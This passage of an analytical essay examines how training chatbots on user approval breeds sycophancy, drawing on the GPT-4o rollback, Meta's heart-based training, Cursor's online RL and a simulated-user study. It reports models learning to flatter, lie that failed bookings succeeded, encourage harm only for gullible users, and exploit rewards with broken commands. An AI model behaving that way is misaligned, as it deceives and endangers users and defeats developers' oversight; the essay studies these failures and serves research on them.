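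In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a firmer account, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that several teams examined the update and found that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This may well be right, but they don't say how the teams reached that conclusion.

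The new model had done well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the ones required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But a small share of users had tried the new version and liked it, and OpenAI sided with them over the testers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that engineers had built many candidate versions and tried a handful on users. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily.

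Users therefore selected twice, first by giving the ratings used in training and then by choosing among finished models. Both selections favored what people liked at the time, so the trial was badly suited to catching an error that the ratings had caused. After the release, many of OpenAI's most vocal users hated the model. They may have differed from the people in the trial, or people may tire of flattery as they get more of it.

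OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat problems with personality and honesty as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some models early, and base training more on long-term satisfaction. The rollback only partly fixed the problem because, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to a version from late March, called GG, that was already sycophantic. It did so because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

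### An earlier experiment with simulated users

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how repeated training on favourable feedback changes a chatbot, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other language models to simulate users. In each round, the simulated users rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The team then trained the next version on the top sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

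The conversations covered four situations, and in each the team had arranged for some bad behaviour to earn good ratings.

| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| therapy-like talk | support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or theft | to encourage the wish and leave out its consequences |
| booking a ticket with a broken tool | not hearing about the error | to claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
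| advice on a risky first step | a good experience after taking it | to make the user more likely to take it |
| political questions | agreement | to agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Giving every user such exploitable tastes is unrealistic, so the team also tested therapy conversations in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harm in conversations with them and behaved properly with everyone else.

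This is consistent with the earlier result that a small minority loses its favourite output, because that result concerns people who select from the same outputs. In a loop shared by two groups, a minority of 2 percent keeps its favourite only if it prefers that output by a reward gap above 3.9, even with very large pools. Williams and colleagues gave the chatbot a short description of each user, and the gameable users came across as gullible or dependent. The description is part of the prompt, and the theory applies to each prompt separately, so these users were the only selectors for conversations like their own.

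The chatbot learned to identify gameable users even when the description did not mention gullibility. In a variant with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the descriptions differed only in favourite colour, red or blue, and the chatbot learned to use that difference. When the opening messages were identical, it could tell the users apart only during the conversation, and it did so less reliably. It then behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with others.

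The team tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data, but this helped little in the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up as much as 75 percent of the data. This was probably because the examples were responses to other prompts, so the share of reference data for the relevant prompts stayed close to zero. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and instead nudged users away from booking at all, a subtler behaviour that the filter often missed.

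Standard public tests of sycophancy and toxicity missed most of the damage. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original, and when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the difference disappeared. Adding safety examples could even improve the scores without removing the behaviour. So the kind of sycophancy test OpenAI lacked might not have caught the problem if it had been confined to a few users.

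No real person took part, and the team designed the feedback so that bad behaviour would be rewarded. The booking tool, for instance, always failed. The experiment shows that a simple training method can produce such behaviour when someone rewards it, but not how often real users reward it. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which ordinary RLHF led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding answers.

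### What companies have measured

The clearest measurements come from *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Meta study that used the hearts people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's answers. Only about 0.1 percent of messages receive a heart, so the team trained a scorer on a million examples to predict them. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, changing only the weight given to this scorer and keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each training step used the best of four candidate answers. The team then randomly assigned real users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

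| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 95 percent interval for the larger gain runs from 19 to 37 percent, and the interval for the smaller gain starts just above zero. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though the same user may send many. The helpfulness score comes from another scorer, not from users.

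The answers became more cheerful without becoming longer, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company. The scorer was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. The retrained models asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the most strongly trained one sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. The goodbyes were unintended and happened because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages with "bye" had received twice as many hearts as the average message.

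Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on whether programmers accept the edits it suggests. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p). This is positive only when p is above 25 percent, so below that the model gets a higher reward for showing nothing. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, and the benefit came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

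Cursor releases a new version of its coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that in a user trial, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. They also describe two ways the agent exploited the reward. Cursor had discarded examples with broken commands, so the agent learned to issue a broken command when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Engineers changed the reward in both cases.

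Ratings can also show what a company would be selecting for if it trained on them directly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, classified more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, looking for ones in which the chatbot might distort someone's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were also above average where users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's guidance and showed signs of regret.

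The study also tested a scorer of the kind Anthropic trains to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The team wrote 360 prompts designed to invite problematic answers, drew up to 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the scorer to select among them. Stronger selection barely changed the share of problematic answers. Users' raw thumbs ratings and a scorer trained for several goals can therefore favour different answers. The comparison is loose, because the ratings cover whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

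These figures all concern text and code. Midjourney's users are the theory's main example, but comparable measurements from an image service do not seem to be public.

### From a choice among candidates to a rating

In the idealised loop, a user sees K candidates and picks one. A chatbot's user usually sees one answer and may rate it, so the Luce choice rule doesn't apply. A similar update still follows. Suppose that output x gets a like with probability ℓ(x) and that the next model copies only liked outputs. Then

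pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · ℓ(x) / Lₜ,

where Lₜ is the average like rate under the current model. This is the exponential tilt with r(x) = log ℓ(x), and it holds without large pools. If people clicked a tenth as often on every output, ℓ and Lₜ would shrink by the same factor and the update would stay the same.

The assumption of unlimited samples fails when clicks are rare. At Meta's rate, a million messages yield about a thousand hearts, spread over many different prompts. Companies therefore train a scorer to predict the missing ratings, which introduces the scorer's own errors.

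Because users choose whether to give feedback, the like rate ℓ(x) depends on both how many users like an answer and how many of those click. Suppose answer A satisfies 90 percent of users, of whom 1 percent click, while B satisfies 60 percent, of whom 3 percent click. Their like rates are 0.9 and 1.8 percent, so the ratio of B's probability to A's doubles in every round. The convergence theorem still holds for the reward based on this rate, but the loop no longer optimises the preferences of users as a whole.

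If Meta had simply retrained on messages with hearts, and "bye" had kept its twofold advantage, the share of messages containing it would have risen from 0.72 percent to 1.4 percent after one round and 2.9 percent after two. The strongest setting produced about the same share as two rounds in a single training run. After eight rounds, most messages would say goodbye. This projection assumes a fixed reward, but users would surely stop rewarding farewells in the middle of a conversation.

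### What the theorems assume and the products lack

Negative feedback can change which output wins. Suppose 2 percent of users like a blunt joke and 2 percent dislike it, while 1 percent like a plain answer and nobody dislikes it. Training only on liked outputs doubles the joke's odds relative to the plain answer in every round. If a dislike cancels a like, the joke scores 0 and the plain answer wins. Rejections can also teach a model to stay silent, as they did with Cursor's Tab model. Training only on accepted suggestions could not teach this, because staying silent gives users nothing to accept. In these cases, it is wrong to assume that training multiplies probabilities by a weight based on positive choices alone. The direction of the result need not change, however. Williams and colleagues also trained only on the best conversations and got similar behaviour, though more slowly and less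 reliably.

A real network also carries what it learns from one prompt to another, which the theory leaves out. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which a reward meant to encourage ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality also favoured answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. This personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. During training, the habit also grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions. The reward never applied to those answers, so exact prompt-by-prompt copying would not have spread the habit to them.

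Other training goals break the assumption of a single reward. Meta's runs also included a penalty for moving away from a fixed base model, which limits the total change. The curated loop has no such limit. OpenAI's method also includes ideal responses written by people or by existing models. If people wrote some of these responses, those act as reference data, and the theorem for loops without reference data does not apply.

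In the theory, each round also starts from the previous round's model. OpenAI says it instead starts each update from a pre-trained base model and applies new post-training. If so, sycophancy doesn't carry over through the model's parameters, but it can return if the company keeps the same reward or trains on the model's outputs. Mentions of goblins seem to have persisted partly through reused outputs, because OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training data. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Composer is closer to the theory, since each cycle adjusts the weights of the version in use. At one version every five hours, a year would contain about 1,750 rounds.

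A limit theorem assumes that the same rule is applied forever, but companies intervene. Cursor changed its reward twice, and it runs tests before each release. Meta's team judged that the middle setting struck a healthier balance. These interventions can stop the drift if the developer has a measure other than the ratings. OpenAI's expert testers provided such a measure in April 2025, but the company overruled them.

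### Convergence or one badly weighted reward

One can read these cases as early stages of the convergence that Ferbach and colleagues proved. In Meta's trial, users gave more hearts when hearts had more weight, and whatever else tended to attract hearts also increased. Meta assigned users to versions at random, so the weight very probably caused the difference. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, the model kept moving toward what its users rewarded over many rounds. The Claude ratings, which come from another company's users, show a similar incentive. On this reading, GPT-4o differed only in moving fast enough for everyone to notice.

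The other reading is that a developer gave one signal too much weight and then corrected it. The GPT-4o update was a single release, and OpenAI reversed it within days. The goblins came from a faulty scorer, not from user ratings, so a strange habit that grows from version to version is not by itself evidence that users selected for it. Meta compared three training runs but did not train a second generation on the hearts users gave the first. None of these companies reports whether the range of its model's answers shrank. The theorem predicts that loss of variety when few outputs tie for the highest reward, whereas a shift in tone fits both readings.

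The second reading fits GPT-4o better because the episode did not involve a series of rounds over which the effects of selection could have accumulated. Meta's trial is good evidence for one part of the theory, that training on what users reward raises the average reward. Evidence about the limit would have to come from a product whose developers keep the same reward over many generations and measure the variety of answers to the same prompts. Composer has gone through enough generations, but its engineers keep repairing the reward.

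Users' approval, however, enters a company's decisions more often than a single bad weight would suggest. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. By late November, customers could choose a friendlier personality.
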